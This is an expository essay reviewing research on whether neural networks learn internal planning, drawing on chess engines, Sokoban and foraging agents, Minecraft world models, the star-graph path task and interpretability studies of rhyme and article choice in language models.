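The most impressive example of play without search is in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024). They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The network solved 95.4% of the test puzzles. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other chess programs.

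Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain this result, because virtually every new game reaches positions that weren't in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in it. They think the network learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But heuristics, such as a rule about forks, also work in positions the network has never seen, so good predictions can't show whether it learned heuristics or an approximation of Stockfish's evaluation.

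Part of the move selection also happens outside the network. A program uses the network to evaluate each legal move (usually about 30) and plays the one with the highest estimate. The designers therefore wrote the comparison between first moves, though the network may or may not compute what follows them.

Ruoss and colleagues also had several chess programs play one another, which shows how much designed search adds.

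| Program | Rating without search | Rating with 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela's move-choosing network | 2292 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | Not applicable |

Leela is rated 566 points higher with search than without it, so by the standard rating formula it would score about 96% of the available points against the version without search. The look-ahead inside the network, whatever its depth, is a poor substitute for search. This is consistent with a network that uses heuristics in many positions and is helped by a fairly short look-ahead in some tactical ones.

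The results of the interventions on Leela are hard to explain with heuristics about the current position alone, at least in the selected puzzles. They don't show how Leela handles quiet positions. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network Ruoss and colleagues trained may also look ahead, because it is similar to Leela in design and strength, but checking this would require the same kind of internal test.

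### When a planner is the teacher

The chess results have a further weakness as evidence about environments, because Leela's network learns from the results of a search algorithm. In Leela's training method, a program plays games against itself and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose each move. The network then learns to predict how often the search examined each option. If the search examined a knight move 600 times, a pawn move 150 times and a rook move 50 times, the network's targets would be 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from search results that an earlier Leela network had helped to produce.

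Leela was therefore learning to imitate the output of a planner that programmers had written. So was Ruoss and colleagues' network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, a 2024 paper on Leela's newer networks, describes it as a search-based algorithm distilled into a neural network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also used Stockfish to train a chess network that plays without search.

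Learning from search results is much easier than learning from wins and losses alone. When a beginner loses after 40 moves, the loss doesn't show which move was the mistake. Search results give detailed feedback on every move, including those whose benefit other moves would have undone.

The training targets didn't supply the network's internal method, though. They include the moves the search favored but not the lines of play it examined, and they don't specify that the network should store a future rook move on the square h4. Leela therefore shows that a network can develop look-ahead on its own when trained to match a planner's choices. It doesn't show that playing chess would produce look-ahead without that planner. A cleaner experiment would train a chess network only on wins and losses, with no search at any stage, and then repeat the same interventions.

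The Sokoban agents come much closer to this. They learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, without imitating a search program that already did the planning. They also had no opponent, so this kind of planning doesn't require one.

### Help from the design, and limits outside the game

Sokoban still takes place in space, and the DRC's designers gave its memory the same layout as the board. Because neighbouring squares are also neighbours in the network, one small set of connections can represent "a push to the right moves the box one square to the right" everywhere on the board. The flat LSTM, which lacked this layout, solved far fewer levels and didn't gain from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, but that network processes the board as a grid too.

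Many problems don't have this structure. In the puzzle of turning 3 into 10 by doubling or subtracting 1, doubling moves 3 by three places along the number line and 5 by five places. A connection that always extends a route by the same distance couldn't represent doubling. A network might still learn another way to plan in such problems, but the Sokoban mechanism wouldn't work there without changes.

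Leela is more flexible because it can pass information between any two squares. But its designers also gave it a description of which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. Neither network had to learn the basic layout of its environment.

The Sokoban agents can solve some Sokoban levels that are larger or have more boxes than those they trained on. The 2019 agent trained on levels with four boxes and lost only 3.5% of its performance with seven. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced their network's output stage, which accepted only 10 × 10 boards, and the modified network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions. It failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 × 16, however long it had to think. In the 2025 work, making the network's route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level. The mechanism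 was evidently general enough for larger boards, but its signals had been too weak to sustain such long routes.

There is no comparable evidence that either system plans outside its game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent that plays Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player, but that agent had learned that game separately. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

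## Do three-dimensional and open-ended worlds produce more planning than simple ones?

The Sokoban agents learned to plan on a small grid. A 3D room or a large open world might give an agent more reasons to look ahead, or it might only make the same decisions harder to see and carry out. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train one agent in a rich world and another in a simple one on the same task, then test both for planning, but most experiments so far have done only half of this.

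### The same task in a room and on a grid

In the most closely matched comparison of a 3D world with a simpler one, *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of network in a simulated 3D room and on a flat grid. The agent received a picture of its surroundings and an instruction such as "put the picture frame on the bed". In the room, it had a first-person view and 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. On the grid, it saw the whole 9 × 9 area from above and could only move one square at a time.

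In both worlds, the agent practised lifting all ten objects but practised putting only three of them on the bed. Hill and colleagues then asked it to put the other seven there.

| World | Accuracy with the seven other objects |
|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 0.40 |
| Grid, 5 × 5 view that moves with the agent | 0.60 |
| Grid, larger moving view that always shows everything | 0.64 |
| 3D room, first-person view | 0.63 |

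Letting the view move with the agent closed 0.20 of the 0.23 gap between the grid and the room. This apparently helped because the agent always appeared at the same point in its own picture. A small moving view also hides distant squares, which might have trained the agent to remember things better, but the agent did just as well when the moving view was large enough to show the whole grid.

These figures are rough because each condition had only five agents and the scores on the two main versions of the grid had a standard deviation of 0.14. The remaining difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. Still, a change of viewpoint, which needs no third dimension, explained most of the room's advantage.

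Hill and colleagues also varied the number of objects in the 3D room. They taught agents instructions like "find something that is not a box" and tested these on objects the agents had never practised negating. The physics stayed the same, but accuracy rose from 0.40 after training with 6 objects to 0.60 with 40 and 0.78 with 100, so variety made a large difference.

In another test, an agent that could move around two objects before choosing one identified new combinations of colour and shape every time. A network that saw only one picture was right 80% of the time. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's greater variety of views. But the agent also learned from the results of its actions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of acting from the effect of seeing more views.

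All these experiments measured generalisation, not planning. Putting a picture frame on the bed takes the same routine as putting a mug there, so an agent that recognises the new object and repeats the routine will succeed without comparing any future steps. Being able to recombine what they know helps both agents that plan and agents that react to what is in front of them.

The 3D room may even make planning harder to learn. A trained agent took about 6 actions to find a toothbrush on the grid and about 20 in the room, mostly because it had to turn and walk more. Suppose an agent has to run ten such errands in the right order, with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward at the end keeps 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of its value on the grid but only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, in the room. Training in the room therefore gives much less weight to whether the agent put the same ten errands in the right order.

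### Foraging in a large world

Open-ended survival puts a different kind of pressure on an agent, because it has several needs and no fixed end point. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies model-free agents trained in ForageWorld, a flat grid of 96 × 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, and obstacles block its view, as they did for the simulated prey that benefited from planning. It has to eat, drink and sleep while avoiding predators. It eats cows, which are found in scattered patches. Each patch runs low as the agent eats, so it has to leave and come back later. Whenever it dies, it starts again in a newly generated arena.

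The agent earns 0.5 points per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 points less for each one below half. An episode can last 100,000 steps, but training gave little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps away. The discount factor was 0.99 and the agents ate about once every 95 steps, so a reward one meal away kept 38% of its value and a reward five meals away kept less than 1%.

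The trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops from their starting point, much as ants and bees do. Later they travelled more directly between food patches they had found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 choices between patches and found that agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and avoided patches where they had met more predators. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

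This behaviour requires memory but not planning, because an agent could store a rough value for each patch and head for the best one.

The main evidence for planning comes from a probe that used the 512 numbers in the agent's memory to predict its future position relative to its starting point. The predictions were better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. In a later summary, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong sign of planning. They add that agents in ForageWorld needed memory, while planning seemed helpful but not necessary.

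The probe may have detected something simpler than a plan. An agent near the eastern edge can't go much farther east, and these agents often returned to their starting point. They also spent about 26% of their steps asleep, when they couldn't move. An agent's current position therefore helps predict its position 50 steps later, whether or not it has a plan. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the probe with a baseline built from the agent's average movement. A stricter control would have predicted the agent's future position from its current position and direction, much like the raw-board control in Sokoban.

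Besides learning to survive, the agents were trained to report their position relative to the start, which helped them represent where they were. Without this extra task, the probe predicted past and future positions no better than chance. Agents trained without it did less well in large arenas but still moved in much the same patterns, so their structured foraging evidently didn't depend on the signal the probe detected.

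No one changed this signal to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, so the case for planning is much weaker than in Sokoban. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), however, describes an experiment that did intervene on navigation memory. The experimenters trained agents without vision to travel from a start to a target. After one agent had finished its journey, they copied its memory into a second agent. The second agent then travelled between the same two points far better than it would have without that memory, and it took shortcuts that skipped the first agent's detours.

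The transplant shows that the memory contained a map and that agents used it, but an agent can use a map without planning, as a fish might. The shortcuts aren't conclusive evidence of planning either, because the first agent's memory had not kept the detours.

In ForageWorld, the extra task of tracking position improved survival in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that knowing one's position is more useful in a bigger world. The researchers didn't test whether larger arenas also produced more planning.

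### Rehearsing a new task

A much smaller world has produced better evidence that agents use imagined futures. For *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025), the Obelisk Team, a group at the Astera Institute, built a 9 × 9 grid with zombies that attack the agent, cows it can kill for a reward, and "angels" that kill zombies. The agent can pick up a special block and use it once, either to kill a creature or to break down a door.

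In the test, several zombies roam the open part of the grid, some angels are shut in one room and a cow is in another. The agent has one special block. Using it on a zombie leaves the other zombies free to attack, and using it on the cow's door achieves nothing. The best choice is to use it to let the angels out, because they will then kill all the zombies.

No training task contained zombies, angels and special blocks together. The agent could learn how each worked with one of the others, but it could not have memorised the solution to a task with all three. It rehearsed the task three times, for 30 steps each, before making one real attempt of the same length. In the test, a separate world model predicted what would happen in the rehearsals. The agent remembered all three rehearsals, and training rewarded only the final attempt.

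The agent rarely freed the angels in its first rehearsal but did so more often in later ones. To check whether the rehearsals influenced its choice, the Obelisk Team changed the reward it received during rehearsals when an angel killed a zombie. The rehearsals in this experiment used the real simulator instead of the world model.

| Reward during rehearsal when an angel kills a zombie | Agents that freed the angels in the real attempt |
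|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

The agent's network was the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from what happened in the rehearsals. Many agents still freed the angels when the reward was zero, perhaps because freeing them also stops the zombies from attacking. Even with a penalty, 25% freed them, which suggests some built-in preference for opening the door or a failure to use the rehearsals fully.

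This counts as planning, but the designers supplied much of it. They gave the agent a world model and decided that it would rehearse, how often, and for how long. The agent learned what to try in each rehearsal and how to use the results. Its average score in the new task stayed well below the maximum of 8, partly because the world model made mistakes. When the real simulator replaced the world model, the agent chose the right door much more often.

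The choice of training tasks may matter more than the physics of this world. The team regularly generated new tasks at random and compared the agent's score on its first rehearsal with its score on the final attempt. They kept the tasks where the score rose most, that is, those where rehearsal helped most. Training therefore selected directly for planning, as Ngo's argument requires, in a world with hardly any physical detail. The experiment doesn't show how much selecting tasks this way contributed, because the team didn't report a matching agent trained on unselected tasks.

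### Practice in varied 3D worlds

DeepMind has trained agents on huge numbers of tasks in 3D worlds. Its XLand system, introduced in 2021, generates worlds and games with different layouts, objects and goals, including games with other players. Its Adaptive Agent, from 2023, learned to handle unfamiliar tasks in a later version of XLand by improving over a few attempts.

An agent that improves over a few attempts can learn quickly, but it doesn't necessarily look ahead. It can try three doors and remember which one led to a reward without predicting anything. The Obelisk agent trained in nearly the same way, because the simulator supplied its rehearsals, which were in effect practice attempts. The rehearsals became forethought only in the test, when a world model replaced the simulator and the agent could find out what an action would do without taking it.

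Both DeepMind projects favoured training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. This rule doesn't favour planning in particular, because a task's difficulty can also come from needing good aim or a good memory. The tasks varied too much for agents to succeed by memorising solutions, but they could have succeeded either by comparing possible futures or by learning very general habits of exploration.

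XLand also combines physical content with variety and, in many games, opponents. XLand-MiniGrid, a later project, offers similar families of tasks on flat grids. Researchers could use it to keep the variety while removing the third dimension, and then test agents from both worlds with the same interventions.

### Learning Minecraft by imagining it

Minecraft takes place in an unlimited 3D world that is different in every game. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, and use each tool to obtain the material for a better one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that an agent called Dreamer was the first to do this from scratch, without human examples or a designed sequence of lessons. Every Dreamer agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps. Several strong competing methods got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond.

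Dreamer learns a world model, mostly by predicting what it will observe, and then practises inside that model, which is called background planning. When it plays Minecraft itself, its policy picks each action without simulating possible futures in the world model. Dreamer's designers wrote the procedure for imagining futures and learning from them, so its success in collecting diamonds isn't evidence that the 3D world caused an agent to invent planning.

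The policy itself might still have learned to look ahead, but it doesn't have to for this task. Much of the plan is the same in every game because the order of tools is fixed, even though the land changes. An agent can learn to look for stone whenever it has a wooden pickaxe and for iron whenever it has a stone one.

A later version, Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025), learned to get diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned a world model from recorded play and trained its policy entirely inside that model. It clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that had also learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. Training inside the model also worked better than only imitating the recorded players.

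This result weakens the claim that an agent has to act in the environment it will later face. Dreamer 4 did act during training, but inside its own model of the game. The recordings still had to contain the effects of actions, so the result doesn't show that any kind of passive observation is enough.

Dreamer 4's imagined futures were short compared to the task. Its world model worked with the last 192 frames of the game, which is less than ten seconds at Minecraft's 20 steps per second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Because the model could cover only a small part of the task at once, the policy had to learn which intermediate situations were promising.

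### Plans written in words

Language models can write their plans in words, so researchers can read them. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) used Crafter, a 2D survival game with 22 achievements, inspired by Minecraft. The model reads a description of its surroundings and replies with an action. It can write a plan first, which it can still see at later steps until it replaces it.

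Before training any models, Paglieri and colleagues tested how often a model should plan. They told an existing model with 70 billion parameters to write a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. It did best with intermediate intervals. They found the same pattern in a task with no objects or physics, where the model had to reach a target in a partly hidden network of numbered points. The model backtracked most when it planned at every step, and it kept changing its plan. It also backtracked a lot when it never planned.

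The benefit of an occasional plan therefore didn't depend on a simulated physical world. The comparison shows where plans are useful, but it doesn't show where the ability to plan comes from, because this model could already write plans.

The next experiment isolated the effect of written plans in training data. The 70-billion-parameter model played 1,024 games of Crafter and wrote a plan every few steps. Paglieri and colleagues then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate these games, one on the plans and actions and the other on the same actions with the plans deleted.

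The copy that learned the plans progressed significantly further in the game, and training changed its general behaviour less. Plans probably make actions easier to understand and imitate. Walking past a tree could look arbitrary without a note such as "get iron from the cave" to explain it. This resembles the argument that a model can predict a novel better if it infers what the author is working towards.

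During play, only the copy trained on plans could write a plan and consult it later, and it did more computation before some of its actions. So its higher score doesn't show that it had become better at latent planning. A further test could have prevented both copies from writing plans during play.

Paglieri and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning in the game. Among models that hadn't first imitated the recorded games, the one told to plan did worse than the one told only to act. But among models that had, the one that had learned to write plans improved faster and reached difficult achievements more consistently than the one that had learned only actions.

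Crafter evidently rewards good plans, since the agents that could make them did better. But in these experiments, that reward wasn't enough to turn the original model's poor plans into useful ones, which fits Ngo's hard paths hypothesis. The experiments used one small model and limited training, so a larger model or longer training might have produced useful plans without the examples.

As training continued, the agents wrote fewer and shorter plans while their scores rose. Penalizing them for each token of a plan reduced their planning further but hardly affected their scores. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have moved into the policy. It could have become latent planning or habit, as when a rat runs a familiar maze. The experiments can't distinguish the two because the researchers didn't look inside the network.

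Written plans could guide the agent's actions. When people supplied the plans, the trained agent followed them and mined a diamond after about 20 attempts, which no agent managed alone. In another game, an agent correctly planned to make an iron pickaxe and collected the iron, but tried to make the tool without checking that it was near a furnace, as that step required.

### Language models in generated 3D worlds

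Newer agents use language models to act in 3D worlds. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose agent, based on Google's Gemini family of language models, that follows instructions in 3D video games. DeepMind has also tried the agent in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive surroundings from a written description.

Genie could provide a far greater variety of worlds than designers can build by hand. Whether a generated world rewards long plans depends on how consistent it is. Suppose an agent finds a locked door, leaves to look for a key and comes back ten minutes later. The search is useful only if the door is still there and still locked. If the generator doesn't preserve the door, the agent does better by reacting to whatever it sees next, however realistic the scenery looks.

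Using a language model also makes it harder to tell what the agent learned from the 3D worlds. If SIMA 2 looks for a key before trying a door, it may have learned this by playing or from the many descriptions of keys and doors in Gemini's training text. Success in an unfamiliar 3D world would show that the agent can apply what it knows there, but not whether training in 3D made it better at planning. To test that, researchers would have to give the original Gemini model and the 3D-trained agent the same problems, in words or on a simple grid, and compare their plans.

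## Does training on text prediction alone produce planning?

A language model that plans in a 3D world may have learned to plan from text before it entered that world. Developers usually train these models in two stages. They first train a model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further on example conversations, often with rewards for good answers, to produce an *instruction-tuned* model that does what users ask. To find out what prediction produces by itself, researchers have to study a base model or a small model they have trained only on prediction. Most studies of planning inside language models use instruction-tuned ones, so they provide limited evidence about text prediction alone.

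Training a model to predict text rewards it somewhat for recognising an author's plans. But the usual training method gives the model the actual preceding text at each step, which reveals much of the answer and can remove the need to look ahead.

### The star graph

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a very simple task in which the right first step depends on a later one. Several paths of equal length lead away from a central node and never meet. The model reads all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them.

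With two paths of three nodes each, a graph might look like this:

- 7 → 12 → 45 → 3
- 7 → 30 → 8 → 21

The model's input contains only a shuffled list of links (8–21, 7–12, 45–3, 7–30, 12–45, 30–8), the start 7 and the goal 21. The answer is 7, 30, 8, 21. Since 12 and 30 are both one step from the start, the model has to trace where they lead before it can choose between them. The easiest way is to work backwards from 21, since only 8 leads to 21 and only 30 leads to 8.

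In standard training, called *teacher forcing*, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens. When it predicts 8, its input already includes "7, 30", so it can find the connection that begins with 30 and copy the other number. It can predict 21 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut doesn't work for the first step, because two connections begin with 7.

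Several models trained on 200,000 graphs learned to get every training answer right, and were then tested on new graphs of the same shape. With d paths, they were right about 1/d of the time, which is 50% for two paths, 20% for five and 10% for ten. A model would get the same score by choosing a path at random and following it to the end. GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text, did no better than a small model trained from scratch. Mamba, a network with a different design, failed too. The models had presumably memorised the first steps for the training graphs, since what they learned about first steps didn't carry over to new graphs.

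A later paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), points out that the failure occurs even with only two paths of length five.

To check that the models relied on the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan wrote a randomly chosen first step into the answer and let the models continue. They nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were on graphs with many paths, which were hard to train on.

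Critics of language models often describe a different problem, the build-up of small errors. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. Such a model may still have learned a good plan, which a program could recover by checking the model's work and going back after each mistake. On the star graph, the model is guessing from the first step, so there is no plan to recover.

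### Why the first step stays hard

Once the model has learned the shortcut, almost all of its remaining loss comes from the first step. With two paths, guessing that step at random adds one bit of loss, and the rest of the answer adds almost none. Based on the argument from predicting planners, we would expect the model to learn to look ahead at this point, but a strong incentive doesn't help much if the feedback doesn't show how to improve.

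To find the first step, the network has to chain several lookups back from the goal, and the result is right only if every lookup is right. Suppose it needs five lookups and could try ten operations for each. That makes 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct lookups usually does no better than one with none. If training gave separate feedback on each lookup, the network could find all five in at most 50 tries. Predicting the later nodes in the answer could have provided this feedback, but the network no longer needs to trace back from the goal to predict them. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the first step without this feedback grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

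The star graph is therefore a small example of Ngo's hard paths, because looking ahead would pay but gradual improvement doesn't lead there.

Two changes to the training can repair the failure, though the second works only on some graphs.

| What the model writes | What it sees besides the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path from start to goal (standard) | Correct earlier nodes | Right about 1/d of the time |
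| Path from goal to start | Correct earlier nodes | Much better; even models trained from scratch solve the task |
| Path from start to goal | Meaningless placeholders | Usually can't learn the training graphs; does well on some easier ones |

Writing the path backwards removes the need to plan, because each node has only one node before it. Networks succeed at this, which shows that they can learn the individual lookups. The version with placeholders, called *teacherless training*, is a better test of planning because the model still has to give the first step first but can no longer copy its way along the path. When this training worked, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it were working back from the goal. But *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* notes that the method did not work consistently.

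Neither change adds space, objects or physics, so a lack of physical content can't explain the original failure. The model failed because of how much of the answer it received as input during training. A model could also avoid the problem by writing the path backwards in its working before answering, but it would then be planning in writing.

It is less clear how far the star graph results apply to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a story that opens with a conflict, then gives a backstory that is used to resolve it. A model that has read the conflict and backstory can predict the resolution without learning how to plan such a story. They expect this model to invent conflicts at random when it writes and force a resolution afterwards, but they did not test this. Ordinary text also contains many easier cases, where a choice depends on something only a word or two ahead. A model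 might learn to plan in these cases first, whereas the star graph has no easier version to learn from.

### Small models that found the path

Models trained on prediction alone can sometimes find paths. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained models with the design of GPT-3 Small, the smallest version of GPT-3, on a similar task. Each graph had two correct paths from start to goal and a decoy path. The model had to find two nodes between the start and the goal in the short version and four in the long version.

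One study examined how much of the later path a model had worked out before it wrote anything. The researchers took the model's activations while it read the graph and compressed them into a single code from a limited set. They did the same for its activations at each step of the answer, then calculated the *mutual information* between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

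This information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens when the models completed strings from an artificial grammar, but it stayed fairly high on the path-finding tasks. In the short version of the path-finding task, the activations from reading the graph contained more information about the second of the two missing nodes than about the first, which would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal.

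The models also seemed to represent a correct path they didn't use. For short graphs that the model solved, its initial activations contained 7.6 times as much mutual information about the other correct path as about the decoy. For long graphs, the ratio was only 1.45. This resembles a comparison between alternatives, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the model would switch paths. They also say that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning.

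The models solved 92% of the short graphs and 60% of the long ones. Solving 60% may not require planning. In the example that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues print, one of the three branches from the start is wrong. If this is true of every graph, a model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would be right two times out of three. The 92% is harder to explain this way.

This success may be compatible with the failure on the star graph. Here, the start and goal had the same numbers in every graph, and the short version required only two missing nodes. With so few lookups to chain together, the model may learn the right combination before the exponential growth becomes a problem.

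Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, which should discourage short-sightedness. This raised accuracy on long graphs to 85%, but accuracy on short graphs was 88%, slightly lower than for the ordinary models. Across all their experiments, they found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

### Is predicting the next token the same as planning a sequence?

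A theoretical argument seems to make these experiments unnecessary. The argument is that next-token prediction is equivalent to modelling whole sequences, so training a model to predict the next token in effect trains it to plan the entire text. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) takes this argument from 2025 work by Blondel and colleagues.

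The probability of a particular next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete continuations that begin with it. Suppose the text "Someone who handles financial records is" has three possible continuations.

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| an accountant | 50% |
| a bookkeeper | 30% |
| an auditor | 20% |

The correct prediction for the next word is 70% "an" and 30% "a". To get these probabilities exactly right, a model has to weight every possible ending correctly, even though it predicts only one word.

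However, the rule defines a perfect prediction but doesn't explain how a model arrives at it. A model that had memorised how often "an" follows such sentences would also answer 70%. The rule also weights continuations by how likely they are, whereas a planner compares them by how good their results would be. Finally, training may never produce a perfect predictor. On the star graph with two paths, a perfect predictor would give the correct first step 100% probability, but the trained models were right half the time.

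Yan and colleagues accept the equivalence and ask why real models still seem short-sighted. They suggest that text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a language model, so it starts with an uncertain plan and revises it. The plan should become more stable as the model writes more of the text itself.

Researchers tested this with two instruction-tuned models, a Qwen and a Llama, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model produced 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, with different starting heights. The researchers then tried to predict later guesses from the model's activations. Their predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead. But activations eight tokens (about three guesses) before a guess predicted it much better later in the list, where they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

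This could mean that the models settled on a plan. But they always output their most likely next token, which can lead to a repeating pattern. Later numbers would then be easy to predict from the activations even if the model did not represent them in advance.

In a second experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers and had to continue the list. They then continued a list of their own numbers. If unfamiliar text causes the problem, their first number should be closer to the true average the second time. For Llama, this happened clearly with three of the seven averages tested. When the true average was 10, for example, its first number averaged −1.9 after the original list and 9.4 after its own. Llama got significantly worse with two other averages, and Qwen showed no significant difference with any of the seven. The evidence for this explanation is therefore mixed, and because both models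 were instruction-tuned, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text prediction.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Better evidence comes from studies that change a model's activations and observe what it then writes. The best known is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit".

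The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activation that usually correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. As Nainani and colleagues describe the experiment, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit", with changes to the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

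Haiku therefore represented a possible ending when it began the line, and it had an alternative available. This meets much of the definition of planning, though the experiment doesn't show how Haiku compared the two words or whether it evaluated what each would require of the rest of the line. Haiku was also instruction-tuned, so its ability could come partly from training that rewarded good answers.

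### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in models of different sizes. They set two requirements for latent planning. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for the later word.

The paper's simplest test uses the sentence about financial records. If the model is to write "accountant", it has to write "an" first, even though "a" is much more common in English. The test covered instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an".

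The two smallest models always wrote "a". Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. This model had features for "accountant" that were active before it chose the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched such features off, the models became less likely to write "an" in sentences they had previously got right. Making the features five times as strong often corrected sentences that a model had got wrong, but doing the same with random features didn't help.

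The features for "accountant" seem to influence the choice of "an" through intermediate features, including ones that stand for "say *an*". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features might instead increase the chance of "an" directly, because the two words so often occur together. They strengthened the "accountant" features but stopped them from affecting any other features, and most of the benefit of strengthening them disappeared.

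Another test makes it less likely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single phrase instead of choosing "an" because it plans to write "accountant". Models read that four of five dogs had left, then had to continue "Now there", where the correct verb depends on the number that follows. Models with at least 8 billion parameters correctly wrote "is" before "1". The smallest models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the answer early enough to choose the verb.

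The ability varied across languages. In Spanish, even the best models chose the feminine article "la" correctly less than 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features to intervene on. In Chinese, a number normally needs a measure word that fits the noun after it, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing one noun's features with another's changed the measure word as expected in up to 52% of cases, and this generally worked better in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have separate mechanisms for different tasks rather than one general ability to plan.

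These plans are also short. Choosing "an" because of "accountant" means looking only one word ahead. This satisfies Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it doesn't require the model to compare several sequences of words.

### When models leave the rhyme until last

Couplets require a longer plan, and the Qwen models did much worse on them. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines and asked for a second line that rhymed. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seems to have written most of each line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that mark this position caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

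Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another. In the larger models, the line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and some earlier words changed too. To test whether these earlier changes helped set up the new rhyme, they removed the last word and had the model generate it again, while still steering it towards the new sound. The altered line led to the new rhyme no more often than the original line did. The models had kept track of the required sound, but they hadn't chosen the earlier words to lead to a particular final word.

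There were a few exceptions over shorter distances. Some features made the 14-billion-parameter model write phrases such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream", in which the earlier words lead up to the last one. But when Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the results contained the intended word, made sense and led up to the word.

A language model can write a good rhyme without any detectable plan. Nainani and colleagues gave the first line of Anthropic's original couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model with 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features related to the sounds and to the idea of a compulsion combined to produce "habit", but they affected the word only when the model was about to write it. Suppressing them earlier didn't change the rest of the line.

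Gemma did sometimes appear to plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks it had solved, and their method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 didn't fit clearly into either group. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as item 1. Just before the model wrote a comma, it already had a feature for the "1" it would write eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

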